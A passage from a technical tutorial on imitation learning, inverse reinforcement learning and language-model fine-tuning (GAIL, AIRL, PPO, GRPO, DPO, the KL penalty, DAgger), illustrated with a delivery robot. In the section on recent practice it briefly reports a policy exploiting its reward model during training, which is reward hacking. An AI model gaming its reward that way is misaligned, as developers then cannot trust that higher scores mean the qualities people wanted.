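The entropy term λH(π) rewards randomness in the policy. If d_E and d_π measure how often the demonstrator and the policy produce a pair, the best possible discriminator is

D*(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / [d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a)]

In the delivery robot's first square, the demonstrator always goes up. If the untrained policy goes up half the time and right half the time, D* is 1/(1 + ½) = 0.67 for going up and zero for going right. GAIL therefore gives the lowest possible reward to going right, which is the first move of the best route. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D* is one half everywhere and no longer distinguishes good moves from bad ones.

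GAIL can still imitate the expert better than behavioural cloning, because its policy is trained in the environment and can learn to return to the demonstrated states after a mistake. Researchers have since adapted adversarial rewards to language models.

### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire's learner can beat the demonstrator because it uses a fact that the recordings do not contain, namely whether each feature is good or bad. The engineer defines every feature so that more of it is better, which means that no weight in the true reward is negative. The weights add up to one. The learner then looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed lead over the demonstrator:

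v* = max over π, min over w: [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

This is a game in which an opponent chooses the weights least favourable to the learner. In each round, the algorithm shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator, then runs reinforcement learning with the new weights. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all rounds, and its return is at least the demonstrator's plus v* − ε, where the lead v* is never negative.

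Suppose the delivery robot's engineer knows only that moves and turns are both bad. The demonstrator averages ten moves and two turns, while the straight route takes four moves and no turns. The straight route saves six moves and two turns, so it beats the demonstrator by at least 2 however the true reward weighs them. This guarantee requires the engineer to be sure of the signs. Someone unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but a gain on one is then a loss on the other, so v* falls to zero and the algorithm imitates the demonstrator.

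Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's in a driving simulator. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. Both learners matched its speed, but Abbeel and Ng's also matched its collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's averaged 0.5 per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's learner copied this too, whereas Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed without collisions. Syed and Schapire's algorithm produced the same result with no demonstrator, so the improvement over this second demonstrator came from knowing whether each feature raises or lowers the reward.

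### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even a flawless demonstrator leaves the reward uncertain. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. This is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along a delivery route except for h at the goal minus h at the start, and every route has the same two endpoints. The best policy therefore stays the same. If h is minus the distance to the customer, the new rewards are the robot's advantages, 0 for a move towards the customer and −2 for a move away.

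The two rewards can lead to different behaviour once the environment changes. Suppose the robot has stored the shaped reward as a table in which pressing "right" earns 0 and pressing "up" earns −2. Someone then builds a wall across the bottom row. Going around the wall loses 2 points, while pushing against it earns 0 each time, so a robot that maximises the reward in the table stays at the wall forever. A robot that maximises the true reward would take the six-move route around it.

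A 2018 method by Justin Fu and colleagues, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL, tries to remove the shaping. Its discriminator has the form

D = exp f / [exp f + π(a|s)], with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term h is meant to capture everything that depends on how the environment works, so that g can serve as the reward in a new environment. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. GAIL's policy failed completely, but a robot trained on AIRL's reward developed a new way of crawling. Fu and colleagues also proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if actions have predictable results and the reward depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust warn that if the reward also depends on the action, changes in h can offset changes in g.

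Whether a reward can be recovered also depends on the environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that a state-only reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when constant shaping functions are the only ones that change the reward by an amount depending only on the state. The delivery robot's grid does not meet this condition. If its squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so a bonus of 1 on black squares and a penalty of 1 on white ones cancel out over any trip. If the robot could also wait, it would stay on a black square to collect the bonus, and its behaviour would reveal the difference.

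*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limit on what behaviour reveals about the reward from small tabular problems to general state and action spaces. If a demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model in a fixed environment, their behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to events with probability zero. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that perfectly explain a policy. One of them is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, which amounts to rewarding the agent for copying the demonstrator.

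Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, determine the reward up to a constant. Their proof also assumes the maximum-entropy model. In the delivery robot example, a good demonstrator who steers around the wall shows that pressing "right" has no value in itself.

Another solution is to fix some rewards in advance. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in every state, which determines the rest. A 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, set the reward for quitting to zero and could then separate the value of the current chapter from the expected value of later ones. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also uses a normalisation to select one reward function from the set of equivalent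 ones. If the assumed value is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, so researchers cannot detect the error from the data.

### Goals and mistakes

All these results assume we know how the demonstrator chooses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns rewards into behaviour, biases included. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

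Any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward. The delivery robot's detour, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

- The demonstrator wants a fast delivery but has a bad habit.
- The demonstrator wants to take the detour and does so competently.
- The demonstrator wants nothing and always steers this way.
- The demonstrator hates every move of the detour and always picks the most hated option.

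Seeing the demonstrator in more environments does not help, because each description can include a rule for those environments too. For any policy the observer adopts, there is a compatible reward function under which the policy's shortfall is at least half the worst possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not reliably identify the demonstrator's real goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Anyone who has p and R can compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The last three descriptions add almost nothing to π. For instance, a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for everything else takes a single extra instruction. A sensible account of someone's goals and biases needs more information, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour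 are mistakes. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the opposite of a person's goals is about as simple as their real ones.

The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the sensible account the shortest. Whatever the language, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's goals or rationality that behaviour alone cannot establish. Examples are treating mistakes as random, as maximum entropy does, and fixing the signs of the features, as Syed and Schapire do.

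Kim and colleagues assume an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short. If a demonstrator's return is at most ε below the best possible, they can rule out every reward under which the gap would be larger. Each new demonstrator can eliminate more rewards, and if the demonstrators vary enough, the remaining set can identify the best behaviour even if nobody demonstrated it. For the delivery robot, the demonstrator averages −10 and the best route earns −4, so a limit of six points keeps the true reward in the set, while a limit of five would exclude it. A constant reward satisfies any limit, so the method needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues also proved that maximum entropy and a ranking-based method can both retain a fixed error on data for which the error bound of Kim and colleagues' method is close to zero.

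Comparisons add information of a different kind, since ranking the robot's trips by speed would rule out a reward for longer ones. They don't remove the need for assumptions. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of preferring A to B as

β(v_A − v_B) + η

where v_A and v_B are the rewards, β is the attention the judge pays to the difference, and η is a default tendency to pick A. If a judge picks A 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. A may be better by 1 point, or it may be worse by 1 point and benefit from a default of 2. More comparisons of the same kind or a larger network cannot decide between the two.

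## Training a policy on the learned reward

Once the reward function is fitted, the policy makes attempts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Zeng, Viano and colleagues explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) that, for a language model, this stage needs prompts but no further judgements. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives figures for InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. Its reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and the policy then trained on 31,000 prompts without anyone having to judge its answers.

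A learned reward saves more expert time as the policy makes more attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sampled 64 answers to each question and had a pool of about 144,000 questions, so one pass would produce about 9 million answers. A person who spent four seconds checking each answer would need roughly 10,000 hours, and checking a maths solution usually takes longer than four seconds.

### Policy gradients

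A policy-gradient method changes the policy's weights θ after each batch of attempts according to

Δθ ∝ Â · ∇ log π(a|s)

Moving the policy's parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) makes action a more likely in state s. The factor Â estimates the advantage, which here means how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state, not how far it fell short of the best action. The update makes the action more likely if Â is positive and less likely if Â is negative.

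Suppose the delivery robot tries a four-move and an eight-move trip, with returns of −4 and −8. The average is −6, so the short trip has an advantage of +2 and the long one −2. Using the raw returns would make both trips less likely, especially the long one. Over many batches, raw returns would still favour short trips, but each update would be much noisier. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action, such as the average return from that state, leaves the expected update unchanged.

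A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward model usually scores only the finished answer. Engineers therefore often treat the whole answer as one action and don't use discounting.

**PPO.** Reusing a batch for several updates saves computation, but the policy may change so much that the old attempts no longer represent it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limited these changes by maximising

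min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the policy collected the batch. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage gains nothing from rising above 0.12 until the next batch. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random.

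PPO usually estimates advantages with a value network, which predicts the return from each state. For a language model, this is another network about as large as the policy.

**GRPO.** *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation, which removes the value network. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. GRPO then applies the same clipping as PPO.

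Subtracting the group's mean also removes the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt, which comparisons leave undetermined. But dividing by the standard deviation can give small differences, which may be noise in the reward model, as much influence as large ones. For example, rewards of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. Some variants leave out the division for this reason.

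### The KL penalty

Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, but many small steps can still take it a long way. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for the total distance from the reference policy. For a prompt x and answers y, it is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation is over answers drawn from π, and

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

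The distance is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near answers that the reward model scores accurately, which limits over-optimisation, and it stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Define

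π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward in J, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so they sum to 1.

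Suppose three possible answers have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, multiplying each probability by e raised to the answer's reward gives 0.6, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74. Dividing each product by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
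| Reference | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| β close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Each further gain in reward requires moving the policy farther from the reference policy than the last gain did. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Replacing the reward model with one whose scores are more spread out therefore weakens the penalty, even if β stays the same.

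The reference policy is usually trained by imitation, so the formula shows how far a reward can move a policy from the behavior it copied. Suppose a clone of the delivery robot's demonstrator takes the straight route once in a thousand trips and splits the rest equally among the eight-, ten- and twelve-move trips. With a reward of −1 per move, the best policy takes the straight route 12% of the time at β = 1 and 90% of the time at β = 0.5. If the clone never takes the straight route, the best policy never takes it either, for any positive β and however high the route's reward.

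Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, allows more than 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. PPO and GRPO therefore use sampled answers to approach π*. In language-model training, PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, while standard GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term.

### Best-of-n

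The simplest way to use a reward model doesn't require training the policy further. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With n = 4 in the three-answer example, the chance that at least one answer has a reward of 2 is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. The user gets the answer with a reward of 1 in 53% of cases and the worst answer in 13%. With n = 16, the chance of getting the answer with a reward of 2 rises to 81%.

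Best-of-n sampling requires generating n answers to every question. Rafailov and colleagues call this impractical even for moderate n, and in their dialogue experiment the benefit levelled off at about 128 answers. The method is still a useful test of a reward model, because a disappointing result cannot be due to a badly tuned reinforcement learning run.

Rejection sampling generates and scores many answers only during training. It fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring ones, so the policy imitates its own best attempts. According to Lambert, DeepSeek used this method in 2025 to build a set of about 800,000 examples for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

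### Deriving DPO

The formula for π* also leads to direct preference optimisation. In its rearranged form, it expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, apart from the term β log Z(x). That term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, leaving

P(A ≻ B) = σ(β log[π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)])

Both probabilities on the right are easy to compute for any pair of answers. Replacing π* with the policy being trained and fitting this expression to the expert's choices gives the DPO loss. This is the ordinary reward-model loss with log-probabilities in place of a separate reward.

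The cancellation holds in the three-answer example. At β = 1, the two better answers have implicit rewards of log(0.343/0.1) = 1.23 and log(0.379/0.3) = 0.23. These are lower than the original rewards of 2 and 1 by the same amount, log Z = 0.77, so they still differ by 1. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function equals some policy's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

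DPO weights each pair by σ(−m), where m is the preferred answer's current implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so every margin m starts at zero and every weight at 0.5. When a pair's margin reaches 3, its weight is about 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO needs only two large networks in memory, the policy and the reference policy, while PPO typically keeps four (those two plus the reward model and the value network) and GRPO three. DPO also trains without sampling, which removes a slow step and many settings that engineers would otherwise have to tune.

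DPO learns only from the answers in its data set, which often come from an earlier or a different model. Unlike PPO, it cannot train on extra prompts that have no judgements. *DeepSeekMath* shows why the source of the answers matters, although its comparison concerns rejection sampling. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the current policy and on correct answers from the starting policy gave similar results at first, but using the current policy's answers did better as the policy moved away from where it had started.

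The loss also depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, not on how likely either is. Suppose training lowers the preferred answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.20 and the other's from 0.10 to 0.02. The loss falls because the ratio has grown from 3 to 10, but 18% of the probability has moved to answers that nobody compared. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says its practical effect is not well understood, though it may help explain why methods that sample new answers can outperform basic DPO.

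Online DPO recovers some of the benefits that basic DPO gives up, because the policy writes new pairs of answers during training. A reward model or another judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the DPO loss uses that choice. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains story-writing policies this way. Online DPO requires sampling and a judge during training, which basic DPO does not, but it still needs no value network.

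### Freezing or refreshing the reward model

*Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes freezing the reward model before policy training begins, which is also the usual setup for language models. The expert can then finish judging before policy training, and several training runs can use the same reward model. But as the policy changes, those judgements cover its answers less and less well, which is why Christiano and colleagues had people make new comparisons throughout training.

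*DeepSeekMath* tested a version of GRPO that alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. After each round of policy training, the current policy's answers become new training data for the reward model, mixed with 10% of the older data so that the reward model retains what it learned earlier. The labels came from checking whether the final answers were correct, so updating the reward model took no expert time. For a task such as writing advice, someone or something would have to judge the new answers.

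The algorithm also resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each round, which loosens the KL penalty. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its best policy, two rounds multiply the original reference probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, so two rounds at β = 1 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. With enough resets, the penalty puts almost no limit on how far the policy can move from the original reference, whatever the value of β.

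### What developers use

PPO was the standard choice for language models when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. DPO spread from late 2023, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with it or a variant. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO for a general-purpose assistant and credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and with improving benchmark scores, especially where example answers were scarce.

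By 2026, GRPO and its variants had become standard, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). Other sources of reward now often replace the model of human preferences. For maths and code, a program can check the answer or run tests, and for other tasks a language model can grade answers against a written list of criteria. Preference reward models are still used for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the answer. DeepSeek-R1's final training stage combined program-checked rewards for reasoning with preference rewards for general requests.

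*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO with a learned reward in unusual detail. Its reward model is a language model that compares each new answer with a fixed answer to the same prompt and outputs a verdict. These verdicts worked better than scoring answers one at a time, which put each group's scores within about a quarter of the reward range. Using the reward model's numerical confidence failed because it gave nearly the maximum reward for tiny or non-existent improvements. The reward model was biased towards long answers, so the developers subtracted a length penalty.

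Beam's first training recipe peaked early, then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. The second stopped improving early, while the third and final recipe kept improving throughout. The developers' automated comparisons predicted that the resulting model would beat a competitor, GLM 5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the final recipe improved the qualities people wanted, not just the reward score.

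DPO remains popular where simplicity matters. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Lambert thinks the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO and its variants. He also reports that many developers now switch off the KL penalty when training models to reason. A program that checks a maths answer stays accurate however far the policy moves, so one of the main reasons for the penalty does not apply.

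Several large models from 2026 end their training with a form of imitation. Developers first use reinforcement learning to train separate specialists, for example in coding or maths. A single model then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would give each token. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 combined nine specialists this way and that Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each combined more than ten. These reports show common practice among open-weight developers, but not necessarily among developers of the most capable closed models, who have not published their full training methods.

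## Acting in situations the expert never showed

A cloned policy learns what to do only in the states its demonstrator visited. Suppose the delivery robot is following a cloned policy across the third row when a wheel slips, and it ends up one square lower, in the middle of the second row. None of the three recorded trips passes through that square, so training never penalised any action the policy might take there. If the robot moves at random in every square missing from the recordings, it takes about four moves on average to reach a familiar one, even though the customer is only three moves away from where it landed.

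### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much harm such departures can do. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the clone's error rate is ε, averaged over the states the expert visits. The clone's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as εT². If ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 100, the largest total penalty possible over 100 steps.

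The worst case can happen. A clone that always gets the first move wrong, but would copy the expert perfectly in the next 99 states, has an average error rate of 1%. If the wrong first move takes it off a kerb it cannot climb back up, it never reaches those 99 states and incurs the full penalty of 100.

Errors spread evenly over the trip do less damage. If the clone has a 1% chance at every step of making a mistake it can't recover from, the expected loss is about 0.53 over ten steps and 37 over 100, so making the task ten times as long multiplies the loss by about 70. If each mistake added one unit of loss and the clone then carried on as the expert would, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 1.

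### Practising on one's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

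The extra cost is then about uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and the numbers above, the extra cost is about 1 instead of 100. On the robot's empty grid, u is 2, because a good driver can undo a wrong move with one more move. If a wrong move sends the robot off the kerb, u is close to T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger's ε may also be larger than cloning's, because it covers the states the learner reaches rather than those the expert reaches, and a policy that has to handle more kinds of state may make more errors.

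Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps by the human expert did not improve the clone, because most laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert program always jumped well before an obstacle, so a clone that ended up right against one often got stuck. DAgger added these situations to the training data, and the policy learned to get free.

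This takes a lot of the expert's time. Each lap produced about 1,000 images, and the expert has to give the correct steering for a kart they are not driving. DAgger also counts every disagreement with the expert equally. In their later paper, *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014), Ross and Bagnell object that this is a poor way to learn to drive along a cliff edge, and they instead use how bad the consequences of each action are.

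A reward function gives such penalties without an expert present. If the delivery robot practises from the square where it slipped, it may go back up and rejoin the detour on its first attempt, which takes five moves and earns −5. On another attempt, it goes right and down and earns −3, so training shifts the policy towards the shorter route.

This only works if the learner can practise in the real environment or a simulator. Starting some attempts from states in the demonstrations shortens the search, since the learner doesn't have to reach those states on its own. The reward must also be accurate in every state the learner reaches during practice. The recorded trips contain no direct evidence about the middle of the second row. If a reward network happened to assign +1 to each move there, practice would teach the robot to circle in that part of the row.

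### When cloning avoids the horizon penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the classical analysis makes cloning look worse than it is. They consider whole attempts instead of single steps, using the probability ρ that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. Until the first departure both go through the same states, so the clone can fall short of the expert only in attempts that contain a departure, and then by at most R, the range of the total reward. The clone's expected shortfall is therefore at most Rρ.

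The logarithmic loss −Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) adds up over an attempt to the negative log-probability of the whole recorded sequence of actions. Minimising it drives down ρ itself as the number of demonstrations n grows. If the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses among |Π| candidate policies, then with probability 1 − δ

shortfall ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The bound does not depend on T, the number of steps in the task. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the clone loses at most 14% of R, whether the task takes ten steps or 10,000.

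Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct. Since ρ is at most εT, the shortfall Rρ is at most εT² when R = T. The older analysis estimated ε from the number of demonstrations and then multiplied by the length of the task twice, while Foster and colleagues estimate ρ directly and multiply by R once. Their result depends on several assumptions:

- One of the candidate policies is the expert's own.
- The total reward has a fixed range. If every step can cost one unit, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, though no longer to T².
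- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with T, and the quadratic penalty returns when R = T.
- The expert always acts the same way in the same state. If not, the shortfall shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, and with R = T the worst case needs a number of demonstrations proportional to T².

Foster and colleagues also proved that, when the expert's policy is among the candidates, no interactive method improves on these rates for every set of policies. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not significantly increase the clone's shortfall. The first assumption held in those tests because the expert and clone were networks with the same architecture.

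The learner's set of policies rarely includes one that matches a human expert. In the racing game, the policy was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which can hardly reproduce a person's steering. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of states, cloning that simply counts disagreements can again lose as much as RTε. This part of the classical case still holds, and it applies to many practical systems.

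Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but correcting a bad one is easy. DAgger learns the correction within a few attempts, whereas cloning first has to learn the complicated behaviour. In a related construction, a learner with both interaction and information about the value of each action needs far less data than a learner with only one of them. They call the first example somewhat contrived, but the second is the clearest theoretical case for combining a reward with interaction.

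More data reduces the problem in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) studies policies that carry out several actions before checking the sensors again, which gives them fewer decisions to get wrong. With only 100 demonstrations, compounding errors strongly affected the best number of actions to take between sensor checks. With more demonstrations, this effect weakened, and whether the expert's actions depended only on the current state mattered more.

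### When the environment changes

All these guarantees assume that the clone works in the same environment as the expert. Suppose someone leaves a crate on the square above the delivery robot's starting point. Every recorded trip begins with a move up, so a clone that reads only its position pushes against the crate forever. The reward of −1 per move still ranks every route correctly, and the best one, straight along the bottom row, is still open. But the robot has to practise or plan again in the new layout, because only the reward carries over, not the policy.

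The learned reward must also describe the goal rather than the old route. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AIRL), Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) moved a wall in a small maze so that the agent had to pass it on the right instead of the left. Only AIRL with a reward that depended on the state alone reliably led the agent to the goal. Rewards that also depended on the action sent it back towards the blocked path. In their test with the disabled four-legged robot, training on the state-only reward scored 130, compared with −59 for the copied policy and 316 for training on the true reward. The state-only reward closed about half the gap between copying the policy and training on the true reward.

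Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated random decision problems with 20 states and five actions, in sets of ten versions that shared a reward but differed in their dynamics (the probabilities of moving between states). Each learner received 100 demonstrations, and the researchers measured its largest shortfall across 1,000 unseen versions. The table gives these shortfalls multiplied by 100; lower is better.

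| What the learner did | Versions all differ about equally | Some versions differ much more |
|---|---|---|
| Learned a reward, choosing which versions to see | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Learned a reward, seeing all ten versions in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Imitated experts across several versions | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Cloned the expert in one version | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learned a reward from one version | 18.2 | 24.4 |

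A reward learned from one version did worse than a cloned policy, even though the researchers retrained a policy on that reward for every test, because a single environment leaves part of the reward undetermined. In the first column, most of the improvement over cloning came from varied demonstrations. Imitation across several versions cut the shortfall from 15.1 to 4.9, and learning a reward reduced it further, to about 3. In the second column, a learned reward was clearly better than cloning only when the learner chose where to ask for demonstrations.

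In a maze test, the algorithm often asked for demonstrations in mazes whose goals were out of reach. The simulated expert moved at random there, which revealed that no reachable square was worth more than another. The algorithm did as well with 20 demonstrations when it chose mazes this way as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn. The conditions in these experiments favoured reward learning, because the algorithm knew exactly how the expert chose actions and the problems were small enough to solve without approximation.

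### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

When the learner cannot practise and only recordings exist, offline reinforcement learning can use them if every step comes with a reward. It estimates the return of each action and can join good stretches from different attempts. Many versions deliberately underestimate the returns of actions with little data, to avoid choosing them on weak evidence.

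Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared the two methods in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. In their theory, neither has an advantage if an optimal expert made the recordings and nothing changes afterwards. Both fail only in states missing from the data, where they have to guess unless they can generalise. The bound for cloning is proportional to T/N, where N is the number of individual steps in the data. Each demonstration has about T steps, so this matches the rate per demonstration that Foster and colleagues later found, up to logarithmic factors.

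Offline reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation in three situations. The first is when only a few states are critical. For example, a robot crossing a wide hall can take many directions and needs precision only at the doorway. The reward shows that most directions in the hall are equally good, while a cloned policy is trained to reproduce the expert's arbitrary choices. The second is when starting positions change between recording and use. The third is when the data is noisy because the demonstrator sometimes strays. A cloned policy copies these errors, but a method with access to rewards can learn from them what to avoid and how to recover.

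Kumar and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms and gave each method the same amount of data. The noisy data included failed attempts. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data, untuned | Offline RL, expert data, tuned | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
| Close, open, then grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
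| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

Although the noisy recordings were worse demonstrations, they were much better training data. Without tuning, offline reinforcement learning was no better than cloning on two of the three tasks. Even with tuning, on four hand-manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, it clearly beat cloning on one, did worse on another and roughly tied on two. In a large maze with expert data, cloning succeeded 5% of the time and offline reinforcement learning never succeeded.

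Kumar and colleagues used the tasks' true rewards, so their results show how much having the true reward helps. A learned reward would add its own errors, which are hard to detect without new attempts at the tasks.

### Language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the model normally cannot delete a token. If each token had an independent 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 100-token answer would avoid this 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer almost never. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) notes that some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have suspected that this build-up of errors is a fundamental limitation.

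The calculation assumes that no error can be repaired. A model cannot delete a wrong line, but it can write that the line was wrong and try again. The harm from one error, u in DAgger's bound, therefore depends on the task. One wrong bracket makes a line of code invalid, while a slip in a long calculation does no harm if the model corrects it before giving the answer.

Foster and colleagues point out that predicting the next token is cloning with logarithmic loss, and that a transformer, the usual network for language models, uses the same parameters at every position. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, their bound does not explicitly depend on the answer's length. Length can still matter indirectly. When they trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, longer sequences led to more failures. They attribute this to the expert's behaviour becoming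 harder to represent as sequences grew.

The weak point is again the assumption that the model can represent its expert, here everyone who wrote the training text. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that without this assumption, a learner that must pick a model from a given class cannot in general keep error amplification below a constant times √T, where T is the sequence length (for 10,000 tokens, √T is 100).

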